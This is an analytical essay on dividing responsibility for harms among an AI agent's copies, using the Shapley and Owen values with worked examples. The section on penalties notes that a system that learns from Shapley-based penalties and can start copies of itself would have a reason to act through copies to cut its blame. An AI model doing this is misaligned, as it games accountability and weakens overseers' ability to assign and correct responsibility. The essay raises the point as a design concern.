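# Pooling an AI agent and its copies into one player with the Owen value when responsibility is shared

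## Why the number of copies changes an agent's share of responsibility

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties who jointly produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. Economists use it to split profits and shared costs, and legal scholars and computer scientists use it to split responsibility for a harm, such as among firms that poisoned the same river or AI agents that mishandled a joint task.

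Any such division of responsibility starts from a list of players, which is usually obvious for people and firms. AI agents are systems, now mostly built on large language models, that act toward a goal over many steps. The list is often unclear for them because the same system can run as one instance or many. Three copies of an agent can do the same work and cause the same harm as one instance, yet the Shapley value may assign the three together less responsibility than it assigns the one. One possible fix is the Owen value, which first treats a group of players as one bloc and then divides the bloc's share among its members. No published work seems to use it to divide responsibility when one AI system runs as several copies. The ideas here come from game theory, tort law and research on failures in multi-agent systems, but both the links between them and the arithmetic about copies are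 inferred.

### The responsibility game

A responsibility game consists of a set N of players and a function v that gives, for every subset S of N, how much of the harm would have occurred if only the players in S had acted. No harm occurs if nobody acts, so v(∅) = 0. The actual harm occurs when everybody acts, and setting v(N) = 1 makes every share a fraction of that harm. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rules for measuring players' influence, uses the same general set-up but leaves the meaning of v open. The closest match to reading v as harm comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *How to share joint liability* uses the "potential damage" of a subset of wrongdoers, which is the monetary value of the damage they would have caused without the others.

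Only v(N) describes something that happened. Every other value is counterfactual, so defining it requires specifying what the absent players would have done instead. The obvious baseline is that they would have done nothing, but researchers have used others.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove an agent from a recorded run of a team of large language model agents. The method replays the record up to that agent's first turn. From there, the agent either does nothing or is replaced by a frozen reference model, and the remaining agents write new messages.

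*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the steps of a single agent's run as the players. For a set of steps S, v(S) is the probability that the run still ends badly when the steps in S stay as they were and every other step is redrawn from the same model. The run can end badly even when S is empty, and the shares then add up to less than 1. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total to divide is 0.91, because the run would still end badly 9% of the time if both steps were redrawn. Shah's estimator gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0.

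*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) divides the difference between the best a team could have achieved and what it did achieve. The value of a set of agents S is the improvement that results when its members switch to the best policy open to them while everyone else behaves as before. An agent's blame therefore depends on how good its alternatives were, which a do-nothing baseline leaves out.

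### The Shapley value and its axioms

For a game with n players, the Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S:\,i\notin S} w_s\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w_s=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every group S that excludes player i, and s is the number of players in S. The square bracket holds the player's marginal contribution to S, which is the extra harm done when i joins the group. Suppose the players act one after another in a random order. Player i's Shapley value is the average harm that i adds on arrival, taken over all n! orders. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight equal to the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

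Averaging matters because a single comparison can mislead. The simplest test of influence is to remove one player from the full group and see what changes. If a harm needs two steps, removing either one prevents it, so each has an effect of 1 and looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to 2. Removing a step when the other is already absent changes nothing, so both effects are then 0. Shah uses this case to motivate the Shapley value, which gives each step 1/2.

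Counting harm avoided instead of harm caused also leaves the shares unchanged, as long as the baseline stays fixed. A player adds as much to the harm in one order as it would add to the improvement in the reversed order, and the average includes both orders.

The usual justification for the rule is a list of axioms that no other rule satisfies together. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, works with four (the last has an alternative in his paper). In terms of responsibility they come to this:

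- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), so all of the harm finds an owner and none of it finds two.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same harm to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a court assesses two harms separately, a player's share of both together is the sum of its two shares.

Shapley's original list had three axioms. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, one of them covered both efficiency and the null player condition.

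These axioms all apply to a fixed list of players, so they don't relate a game to the game that results when several players replace one. A rule can therefore satisfy them all and still give one actor different totals depending on how many players it is counted as.

### One AI or three copies

In a made-up case, a harm needs three units of work. An AI does three units and two unconnected outsiders do one each, for a total of five, two more than needed.

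Suppose first that the AI runs as one instance, so there are three players and six possible orders. The two outsiders together supply only two units, so in every order the harm occurs when the AI arrives. The AI's share is therefore 1, and the outsiders are null players who get 0.

Now suppose the AI does the same work as three copies, one unit each. There are now five players, and any three of them are enough to cause the harm. The harm occurs when the third player arrives, and each player is third in one fifth of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/5. (The formula gives the same result. The other four players form six pairs, each with weight 2!·2!/5! = 1/30, and 6 × 1/30 = 1/5.) The AI's total therefore falls to 3/5, and the two outsiders, who had no responsibility when the AI was a single player, now have 2/5 between them.

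Other ways of dividing the same three units give other totals:

| The AI runs as | AI's total share | Each outsider's share |
|---|---|---|
| one player doing 3 units | 1 | 0 |
| two players doing 2 units and 1 unit | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| three players doing 1 unit each | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| six players doing half a unit each | 4/7 | 3/14 |

An AI's share of responsibility falls when it splits because an outsider can then arrive between two of its copies, whereas a single instance brings all three units at once. In the order copy, copy, outsider, outsider, copy, the harm occurs when the first outsider arrives. That outsider takes the responsibility for that order, even though the third copy would have completed the harm anyway. Most of the drop in the AI's share comes with the first split.

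The AI could have caused the harm without the outsiders, but they could not have caused it without the AI. A measure of how much difference each party made should reflect that, and only the first row does so fully. One could argue for 3/5 because the AI did three of the five units of work, but the share matches the proportion of work only because the players are equal in size. The match disappears in the second and fourth rows, where the AI still does three of the five units.

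Naudot and colleagues warn that regrouping the players changes the game, so scores from two groupings are not directly comparable. This is formally right, but the harm, the work and the people affected are the same under every grouping, and whoever has to pay according to the shares will compare them anyway.

The result also depends on the baseline, in which an absent copy's unit of work goes undone. Copies of one system might well cover for each other. If any single copy would have done all three units, then every group that contains a copy causes the harm, and the outsiders are null players again. Each copy gets 1/3, which brings the AI's total back to 1. The dilution therefore depends on treating the copies as independent sources of work, and that claim about the system needs a defense.

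Splitting does not always lower the total, either. Where a harm needs every single player, it raises it.

### The degree of responsibility

The same problem arises in measures that don't average over orders. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines one such measure. An actor is critical if the outcome would have been different without its action. An actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes to the situation that would make it critical, or 0 if the actor is not a cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, each of the winner's voters is critical and has degree 1.

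In the made-up case, the harm depends on the single AI because the outsiders can't cause it alone. No other player has to drop out first, so k = 0 and the AI's degree of responsibility is 1, while each outsider's is 0. With three copies, two other players must drop out before the harm depends on any given copy, so k = 2 and each copy's degree is 1/3. Each outsider's degree also rises from 0 to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern offer another version that weights actors by size, but it gives the same figures here.

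The five degrees add up to 5/3. The three copies' degrees happen to add up to 1, but with one outsider instead of two, each copy would have degree 1/2 and the three would add up to 3/2. The definition doesn't require a fixed total. When two rocks hit a bottle at once and either would have shattered it, each thrower has degree 1/2; when it takes both rocks, each has degree 1. The degree is a sensible measure of how critical somebody was (the authors remark that "degree of criticality" may have been the better name), but it is unsuitable for dividing a bill.

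The Shapley value fixes this because its efficiency property makes the shares add up to the total. It also takes into account what each player adds to every coalition they could join. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players in which players 1 and 3 together are responsible for the outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value as a possible refinement for voters who feel less responsible for a 100–99 result than for a 1–0 result, since their degree is 1 in both cases. If the players are the winner's voters, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

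The Shapley value does not remove the dependence on the number of players. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* describes the degree as designed for comparison across models, whereas the Shapley-based value compares players within one model. Yet the degree is no better at handling copies in the made-up case, since a copy's degree is a third of the single instance's for the same harm.

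### Who uses such shares, and what a penalty would reward

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) is the main attempt to build a theory of blame on the Shapley value. In its motivating example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, and so expects his own choice to make almost no difference. Assessing the fishermen one at a time therefore gives each a blame close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern instead assess groups first. A group's blame depends on how much it could have lowered the probability of the outcome and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The Shapley value then divides the whole group's blame among its members. If the fishermen could have coordinated easily, the group's blame is near 1, and if they are all alike, each receives about 1/100.

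They argue for the rule from the axioms of efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that an agent who contributes more to the blame of every group in one scenario than in another get at least as much blame in the first. They also report a doubt about efficiency. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. Anyone who accepts that will reject the requirement that shares add up to the total, whether or not the agents are copies.

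The causal model in their paper includes a function that assigns each action to an agent, and they consider only cases with one action per agent. The modeller therefore sets the number of agents, which matters a good deal for copies. Three copies that act separately would naturally be entered as three agents, and one instance that does all the work as one.

This is less of a problem in tort law, because the parties are people and firms that a court can usually tell apart. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) treat the wrongdoers as the players. They show that a weighted Shapley value reproduces the two steps by which an influential American restatement of tort law apportions damages, first by causation and then by responsibility. Work on AI agents also uses the Shapley value, but without a settled list of parties. *Automatic Failure Attribution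 and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, uses it to allocate responsibility for failures among agents built on language models.

Yang and colleagues propose using an agent's Shapley value as its reward in training when the team succeeds (for failures, they locate the first error instead). The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments yet. They argue that it discourages redundancy, because an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit. That is true in the orders where the original joins before the duplicate. But symmetry gives the two agents equal shares, so both lose credit. For example, if a task needs a planner and a coder, each gets 1/2. Adding a second coder who does the same work as the first raises the planner's share to 2/3 and leaves each coder with 1/6, so the coders' total falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

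That fall discourages duplication when credit is being shared, but encourages it when blame is. If the harm in the made-up case carries a penalty of 100, the AI's share is 100 as one instance and 60 as three copies, even though it does the same harm. A system that learns from such penalties and can start copies of itself would have a reason to act through them, as would an operator who pays on its behalf. The incentives are imperfect even with a fixed list of players. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that under the Shapley value an agent can receive more blame after switching to a policy that makes the team perform better.

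The legal rule of joint and several liability partly addresses this problem by letting the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. Splitting the AI into copies would therefore not reduce what the victim can collect from its operator. But as Friedenberg and Halpern point out, blame is still likely to matter when the one who paid tries to recover some of the money from the others. The operator of three copies could then ask the two outsiders for 40, while the operator of a single instance could ask for nothing.

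## How the Owen value computes a bloc's share and divides it

The operator of the three copies can ask the outsiders for 40 only because the Shapley value counts each copy as a separate player. Owen (1977), in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, modified the Shapley value for games in which some players are more likely than others to act together, for example because of "personal or political affinities". Game theorists call the result the Owen value. It needs the same players and the same function v as the Shapley value, plus a grouping, which divides all the players into blocs. A player with no partners forms a bloc of one. (The literature's terms are "a priori union" for a bloc and "coalition structure" for a grouping.)

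Somebody has to fix the grouping before the Owen value is calculated, for reasons that vary with the context, as Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) point out in *The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure*. The usual explanation is that players form a bloc to strengthen their bargaining position. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, for example, first establish what each player is worth under a given grouping and then study which groupings would be stable. This explanation fits copies of an AI system badly. If pooling raises their share of a harm, their operator has no reason to volunteer it, so a court or an overseer would have to impose it. Bargaining theory then can't determine the grouping, although the calculation is the same whether the grouping is chosen or imposed.

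### The two stages

The first stage treats each bloc as a single player in a bloc-level game (the "quotient game" in the literature). The value of a set of blocs is the harm that all their members would have caused together, and each bloc's share is its Shapley value in this game.

In the three-copy example, the harm needs three of the five units of work. If the copies form one bloc and each outsider stays alone, the bloc-level game has three players, who do three units, one unit and one unit. This is the same game as when the AI runs as a single instance, so the AI bloc gets 1 and the outsiders get 0.

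The result doesn't depend on how the AI divides its three units. The bloc-level game uses v only for sets that contain all of a bloc or none of it, so the harm that two of the three copies would have done doesn't affect the bloc's share. That share stays the same for any number of copies, as long as splitting doesn't change the work of the AI as a whole. This is the main reason to consider the Owen value for copies. The grouping has to be right, however, because any copy left out of the bloc counts as another outside player.

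The second stage divides the bloc's share among its members, taking the other blocs into account. Owen's rule gives each subgroup of the bloc a claim, equal to the Shapley value the subgroup would have in the bloc-level game if it took the bloc's place and the bloc's other members were absent. *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value* (Giménez and Puente, 2017) describes this claim as what the subgroup would obtain from dealing with the other blocs without its partners. The claims define a new game among the bloc's members, and the Shapley value of that game gives the final shares.

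In the three-copy example, a single copy facing the two outsiders has a claim of 1/3, because the harm needs the copy and both outsiders. Two copies do two units and need one outsider, so their claim is 2/3. All three copies have a claim of 1. Whatever the order, each copy adds 1/3 to the claim of the copies before it, so its share is 1/3.

### The formula and the random orders

Owen's formula carries out both stages at once. Suppose the grouping divides the players into m blocs, G₁ to Gₘ, and player i belongs to bloc Gₖ. Then

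$$\mathrm{Ow}_i=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{k\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{s!\,(g-s-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup S)\bigr]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- M is the set of bloc numbers, 1 to m.
- R is a set of blocs other than player i's own, and r is how many blocs it contains.
- Q_R is the set of all players who belong to the blocs in R.
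- S is a set of player i's fellow bloc members, and s is how many there are.
- g is the number of members in player i's bloc, including i.

The term in square brackets is the harm that i adds when some other blocs have arrived in full, along with some of i's own partners. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for the order of the blocs and one for the order inside bloc Gₖ. The formula never uses cases where only part of another bloc is present.

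For a copy in the three-copy example, m and g are both 3. The bracket equals 1 only if exactly two units of work are already in place, whether from two copies, one copy and one outsider, or two outsiders. Each case has a total weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the copy's share is 3/9, or 1/3.

Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, gives an equivalent description based on random orders. The Shapley value averages over every order of arrival, while the Owen value averages only over those in which each bloc's members arrive consecutively. In the three-copy example, 36 of the 120 possible orders qualify. If the AI bloc arrives before both outsiders, its third copy completes the harm. If one outsider has already arrived, the second copy completes it, and if both have, the first copy does. An outsider never completes the harm, because outsiders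 can no longer arrive between two copies.

The same picture explains why the members' shares add up to the bloc's share. The amounts that the members add as they arrive one after another must sum to the amount that the whole bloc adds. Averaged over the orders, this gives

$$\sum_{i\in G_k}\mathrm{Ow}_i=\Phi_k$$

where Φₖ is the Shapley value of bloc Gₖ in the bloc-level game. This is the bloc-level property, or "quotient game property", which He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, trace to a 1992 paper by Winter.

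An overseer who only wants to know the AI's total share of responsibility can therefore stop after the first stage. This can save a lot of computation because, as Naudot and colleagues note, treating groups as single players reduces the number of subsets to evaluate. With 20 copies and two outsiders, there are about 4.2 million subsets of players but only eight subsets of the three blocs. The second stage requires evaluating the other subsets too, unless the copies are interchangeable, in which case each gets an equal part of the bloc's share.

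A bloc's share also depends on how everyone else is grouped. *The proportional partitional Shapley value* (Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which six players hold one glove each, two right and four left. Every matching pair is worth 1, so the total is 2. A bloc with both right gloves and one left glove gets 7/4 if the other three players stand alone, 5/3 if two of them form a bloc, and 3/2 if all three do. In a dispute about harm, an AI's operator would therefore have an interest in whether the court pools the parties outside the AI's bloc.

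### What the axioms assume

Owen showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom carry over from the Shapley value. Two new axioms take the place of the old symmetry axiom:

- Symmetry within blocs: two members of the same bloc who would add the same harm to every group get the same share.
- Symmetry between blocs: two blocs that would add the same harm to every set of other blocs get the same total.

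The Owen value treats blocs symmetrically, so each bloc counts once, whatever its size. Giménez and Puente work through a game with six players in three blocs, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Applied to harm, suppose first that the harm requires players 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each bloc then gets 1/3, and players 1 and 2 split their bloc's share. If the harm also requires player 5, each bloc still gets 1/3, but players 4 and 5 now divide the share that player 4 had alone. Some variants of the Owen value give larger blocs more weight, but Calvo and Gutiérrez argue that size should matter only when a bloc divides its share among its members.

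A drawback of the Owen value is that two players who do exactly the same thing can get different shares if they belong to different blocs. In the three-copy example, each copy and each outsider does one unit of work, yet a copy gets 1/3 and an outsider gets 0. Belonging to a larger bloc can go with a larger or a smaller share, as a seven-player voting example from Giménez and Puente shows. Players 2, 3 and 5 form a bloc, while players 4 and 6 stand alone. Players 5 and 6 have interchangeable votes, but player 5 gets 1/18 and player 6 gets 0. Players 2, 3 and 4 are also interchangeable, but player 4 gets 1/3 and players 2 and 3 get only 5/36 each.

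An outsider's low share is easy to defend if the copies are one actor, because the outsider then did one unit of work and the AI did three. If the copies are separate actors, a copy can fairly complain that it bears responsibility for something an identical player did without bearing any. The axioms don't determine whether the copies are one actor, so the argument depends entirely on whether grouping them is justified.

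Under the null player axiom, an idle copy gets 0 even if the rest of its bloc was responsible for everything. A player can also get 0 without being idle. The outsiders in the three-copy example get 0 because they are null players in the bloc-level game. They are not null players in the game between individuals, since either of them would have completed the harm after two copies had acted.

In later work, he and his colleagues replace symmetry between blocs with a much narrower requirement. Two blocs must get equal totals only if they depend on each other so heavily that no member of either adds anything until every member of the other has joined. Another axiom, invariance across games, extends the result to all other cases. Roughly, it requires that when all the blocs that matter need one another, a change in how one bloc works internally should not affect the shares in another. Again, only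 the Owen value satisfies these two axioms together with the three carried over and symmetry within blocs.

However, someone who thinks a bloc's size should count has reason to reject even the narrower requirement. It applies only when every member of both blocs is indispensable, which is where giving a bloc of three a larger total than a bloc of one seems most natural. Anyone who rejects equal totals in those cases must also reject the Owen value.

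Additivity is easier to do without. In 2007, Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya showed that additivity and the null player axiom can be replaced with marginality, the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group. So someone who sees no reason why a court should be able to add up two separately assessed harms can still arrive at the Owen value.

The Owen value equals the Shapley value when every player is a bloc of one or when all the players belong to a single bloc. Pooling therefore affects the shares only when some players are left outside the bloc. In the three-copy example, putting the two outsiders into the AI's bloc would return everyone's share to 1/5.

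### An orchestrator and two copies

The copies have done equal work so far. Suppose instead that an AI runs as an orchestrator O, which plans a task and hands out the work, and two worker copies, W1 and W2. An unconnected agent B can also do a worker's job. The harm requires O and at least one of W1, W2 and B.

Without any grouping, O's arrival completes the harm unless O comes first, in which case the next player completes it. O comes first in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 3/4, and W1, W2 and B get 1/12 each. The AI's total is 11/12.

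If O, W1 and W2 form one bloc, the bloc can cause the harm without B, but B can't cause it without the bloc. The bloc's share is therefore 1 and B's is 0.

The Owen value divides the bloc's share using the twelve orders in which the bloc stays together. Each member gets the fraction of these orders in which its arrival completes the harm. B comes before the bloc in six orders, and O completes the harm in all six. The bloc comes first in the other six. O completes the harm in four of these, and W1 and W2 complete it in one each, when O arrives first and that worker second. O therefore gets 10/12, or 5/6, and each worker gets 1/12.

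The claims lead to the same shares. O alone has a claim of 1/2, because it would need B and B would need it. W1 and W2 have no claim without O, separately or together. O with either worker has a claim of 1. If the three members arrive in random order, O adds 1/2 when it comes first and 1 otherwise, so its average contribution is 5/6.

Pooling has moved B's 1/12 to the orchestrator and left the workers where they were.

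B's share is 0, but B still affects the division inside the bloc. If B did not exist, O would get 2/3 and each worker 1/6. B's presence halves the workers' shares because B could have replaced a worker but not O. If both workers had refused to act, O and B would still have caused the harm, whereas nobody could have caused it if O had refused.

Calvo and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*, use a similar case to criticise the Owen value. Two partners, one with only left gloves and the other with only right gloves, form a bloc, and a third player stands alone with a few of each. The quantities are set so that the bloc gets 0.9 in total, which gives each partner 0.45. When a fourth player arrives with a small quantity of left gloves, the newcomer gets nothing and the bloc's total stays at 0.9, but the partner with left gloves drops to 0.425 and the partner with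 right gloves rises to 0.475. Calvo and Gutiérrez compare a bloc to a marriage "for better or for worse", in which an outside change should affect both partners equally.

That demand is reasonable for people who have agreed to share gains and losses, but less convincing for responsibility inside an AI system, where the shares within the bloc are meant to show which part mattered most. An engineer who wants to prevent the next harm should look first at the orchestrator, especially if the orchestrator can find other workers.

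The effect depends on v, specifically on the assumption that O and B would have caused the harm by themselves. If O gives work only to its own copies, B adds nothing to any group, and O and the workers go back to shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

When working out a subgroup's claim, Owen treats its partners as absent. They could instead stay in the game as separate players or form a bloc of their own, but Calvo and Gutiérrez report, citing Hart and Kurz, that all three assumptions produce the same final shares. In the orchestrator example, O's claim when it stands alone is 1/2 if the workers are absent, 3/4 if they stay as separate players and 2/3 if they form a second bloc. The other claims change too, and O's final share is 5/6 in all three cases.

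### Treating blocs as isolated, and sharing within them

Before Owen, Aumann and Dreze had extended the Shapley value to games with blocs in a simpler way in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974). They kept additivity, the null player axiom and symmetry among members of the same bloc, but changed efficiency so that each bloc's shares add up to the harm the bloc would have caused by itself. They proved that the only rule meeting these conditions computes the Shapley value among each bloc's members as if nobody else existed.

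In the orchestrator example, this gives O 2/3, each worker 1/6 and B 0. These shares add up to 1 because the bloc could cause all of the harm alone, but that isn't true in every case. If a harm needs both a copy and an outsider, neither of their blocs can cause it alone, so everyone's share is 0. If either would have been enough, each is responsible for all of the harm, and the shares add up to 2.

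Alonso-Meijide and colleagues call the two approaches "isolated unions" and "bargaining unions". They consider the Owen value unsuitable where blocs have nothing further to do with one another, such as when a government funds separate groups of firms for joint projects that can't be combined into larger ones. The equivalent for harm would be two AI systems that damaged different victims without interacting. Where several blocs contributed to the same damage, treating them as isolated leaves out the question the court has to answer.

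Looking at the bloc in isolation also loses information when the bloc's total is right. Suppose the AI in the earlier example splits its three units between two copies, with one doing two units and the other doing one. If we ignore the outsiders, both copies are needed to cause the harm, so each gets 1/2. The Owen value gives the larger copy 2/3 and the smaller one 1/3, because the larger copy could have caused the harm with one outsider's help, while the smaller would have needed both outsiders.

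Kamijo proposed a rule between the two. The bloc's total is its Shapley value in the bloc-level game, as under the Owen value, but the inner division starts from the bloc in isolation:

$$K_i=\phi_i(G_k)+\frac{\Phi_k-v(G_k)}{g}$$

The first term is player i's Shapley value when only the members of its bloc act. The second is an equal share, among the bloc's g members, of the difference between the bloc's total, Φₖ, and the harm the bloc would have caused alone, v(Gₖ). Kamijo's reason for the equal split is that groups often practice mutual aid, sharing generously even with members who contribute little.

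The table compares the three rules in the orchestrator example and in two smaller cases. In both smaller cases, W1 and W2 form a bloc, W2 is idle, and B is an outsider. Kamijo uses the first of these smaller cases to show where his rule differs from Owen's.

| Rule | Orchestrator example (O, W1, W2, B) | Harm needs both W1 and B (W1, W2, B) | Either W1 or B is enough (W1, W2, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
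| Owen | 5/6, 1/12, 1/12, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Aumann and Dreze | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Kamijo | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4, 1/2 |

Kamijo's rule gives the idle copy W2 a quarter of the responsibility when the harm requires both W1 and B. This might be fair if the copies are identical and chance decided which one received the task. But it would mislead anyone trying to find the part of the system that went wrong.

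The last column shows a more serious problem. W1 could have caused the whole harm alone, but its bloc is responsible for only half of it because B could have done the same. The difference is −1/2, and splitting it equally leaves the idle copy with a responsibility of −1/4. Kamijo notes that the difference can't be negative if the game is superadditive, meaning that any two separate groups achieve at least as much together as the sum of what they achieve apart. Profits from cooperation are often superadditive, but harms with more than one sufficient cause are not, since two agents who could each delete a server alone do no more harm by acting together.

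Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) offer a milder form of sharing. They keep Owen's claims but divide them with a rule that also depends on what the other members contribute. They have in mind groups that look after a weaker member, such as a family with a young child. In both smaller cases, their rule gives 3/8 to W1 and 1/8 to W2, the idle copy, and no share is negative.

The rules of Owen, Kamijo, and Calvo and Gutiérrez all give a bloc the same total. If one operator is responsible for every copy, its share is therefore the same under all three. The choice of rule matters when different parties are responsible for different members, for instance if one company runs the orchestrator and another runs the workers.

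## When pooling raises a bloc's share and when it lowers it

Pooling can raise or lower the AI's share, so it is not always the stricter treatment. It raised the share in both examples so far, from 3/5 to 1 with the three copies and from 11/12 to 1 with the orchestrator and its workers. For other harms it lowers the share, sometimes to a small fraction of what the copies would get separately.

### Harms the AI could have caused alone

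The three-copy example is one of a family. Suppose a harm needs q units of work, an AI does q units, and q − 1 outsiders do one unit each. As a single instance, the AI again has a share of 1. If it runs as q copies, there are 2q − 1 players who all do the same amount of work, so the AI's total is

$$\frac{q}{2q-1}$$

This is 2/3 for two copies, 3/5 for three and 10/19 for ten. It falls towards 1/2 as the number of copies, q, grows, and pooling brings it back to 1 whatever the value of q.

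*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) uses the same game to study votes. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a group wins if its votes reach a threshold. If the threshold is q, and one player has q votes while q − 1 others have one vote each, the large player has all the power but only slightly more than half the votes. Any harm that needs a fixed number of units of work has the same structure, so results about voting power also apply to responsibility.

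### Harms that need every player

Now suppose an unauthorised payment goes through only if nine copies of an AI each confirm one check and a human operator then releases the money. The operator is a player, separate from whoever runs the AI. All ten players are necessary, so the harm occurs when the last one arrives. Each player comes last in a tenth of the orders, so the copies get 9/10 in total and the operator gets 1/10.

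If the copies form one bloc, the bloc-level game has two players, both necessary, so each gets 1/2. Pooling cuts the AI's share from 9/10 to 1/2 and raises the operator's from 1/10 to 1/2.

The general formula takes two steps. If a harm needs all of n actors, each gets 1/n. If one of them runs as k copies and the harm needs every copy, there are n + k − 1 necessary players, and the copies together get

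$$\frac{k}{n+k-1}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{1}{n}$$

The first figure is larger whenever n and k are both at least 2, because nk exceeds n + k − 1 by (n − 1)(k − 1). Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, derived this result for voters who split. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, found the same result for people who sell training data under several names. As the number of copies grows, the first figure approaches 1, however many other actors there are.

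Voters and data sellers want larger shares, so in this case they gain by splitting. Aziz and Paterson add that everybody has the same reason to split, which would make their shares equal again. Blame reverses the incentive, so whoever runs the AI would rather have it counted once. Everyone else would too, which again leaves each actor with 1/n.

### Between the two cases

Most harms probably need some of an AI's copies but not all. Suppose the payment needs the operator and any t of the nine confirmations. If the players arrive in a random order, the operator completes the harm when at least t copies have already arrived. The number of copies ahead of the operator is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, so the operator's share is (10 − t)/10 and the copies' total share is t/10.

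The pooled AI gets 1/2 whatever t is, because the payment in the bloc-level game depends only on whether the AI and the operator both take part. Pooling therefore raises the AI's share if the payment needs four copies or fewer, leaves it unchanged at five, and lowers it at six or more. Counting copies separately lowers their total share when they can substitute for one another and raises it when every copy is indispensable.

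Three examples from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011), restated here in terms of harm, show that a small change in how much work the harm requires can reverse the effect of pooling. Three AI systems do two units of work each, and one of them runs as two copies that do one unit each. If the copies are pooled, they get 1/3 of the responsibility in every case. If the harm requires four units, separate copies also get 1/3 between them, so pooling makes no difference. If it requires five, separate copies get 1/6, so pooling raises their share. If it requires all six, they get 1/2, so pooling lowers it.

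Harms that come in degrees are no easier to predict. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, give two games in which each additional player adds at least as much as the one before:

- Groups of one, two, three and four players produce 1, 3, 6 and 9. Two players get 9/2 between them if they are separate and 14/3 if they merge, so merging raises their total.
- One player produces 1, two produce 2, and all three produce some amount a greater than 3. If a is 6, two players get 4 between them if they are separate and 3.5 if they merge, so merging lowers their total.

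An overseer therefore can't say in advance whether pooling favours the AI. Pooling copies only when that raises their share would use the grouping as a penalty. The better argument for pooling is that it gives the copies the share a single instance would have had for the same work. Someone who accepts that argument when the share rises from 3/5 to 1 should also accept it when the share falls from 9/10 to 1/2.

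### The joint-bargaining paradox

Many game theorists have found it hard to accept that pooling can lower a bloc's share. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi pointed out that players who join forces can end up worse off than if they had bargained separately. If three people must all agree before they can divide a sum of money, each gets 1/3. If two of them form a bloc, the bloc gets 1/2, which leaves its members with 1/4 each. This result, called the joint-bargaining paradox or Harsanyi paradox, is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that players form blocs to strengthen their position.

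When the players are dividing blame, a smaller share is welcome, so the agent and its copies have a clear motive to pool if doing so lowers their share. But pooling may be unfair to the human operator, who can object to bearing half the responsibility when ten parties were each indispensable to the payment. One can reply that the payment needed the consent of two parties, one of which happened to divide its work into nine parts.

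Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, trace the disagreement to a single axiom. They compare the Owen value with a rule that Vidal-Puga had proposed in 2006, which weights blocs by size. Both rules satisfy the same five axioms, and they differ only in what they require when every player is necessary:

- Under the Owen value, a player's share is inversely proportional to the size of its bloc, so all blocs get the same total.
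- Under Vidal-Puga's rule, every player gets the same share whatever the grouping.

Either requirement, together with the other five, leaves only one rule, so the choice of how to divide responsibility for harms that need everybody also settles the shares for all other harms. Someone who thinks the operator should pay 1/10 in the nine-copies example can't treat it as an exception and otherwise keep the Owen value.

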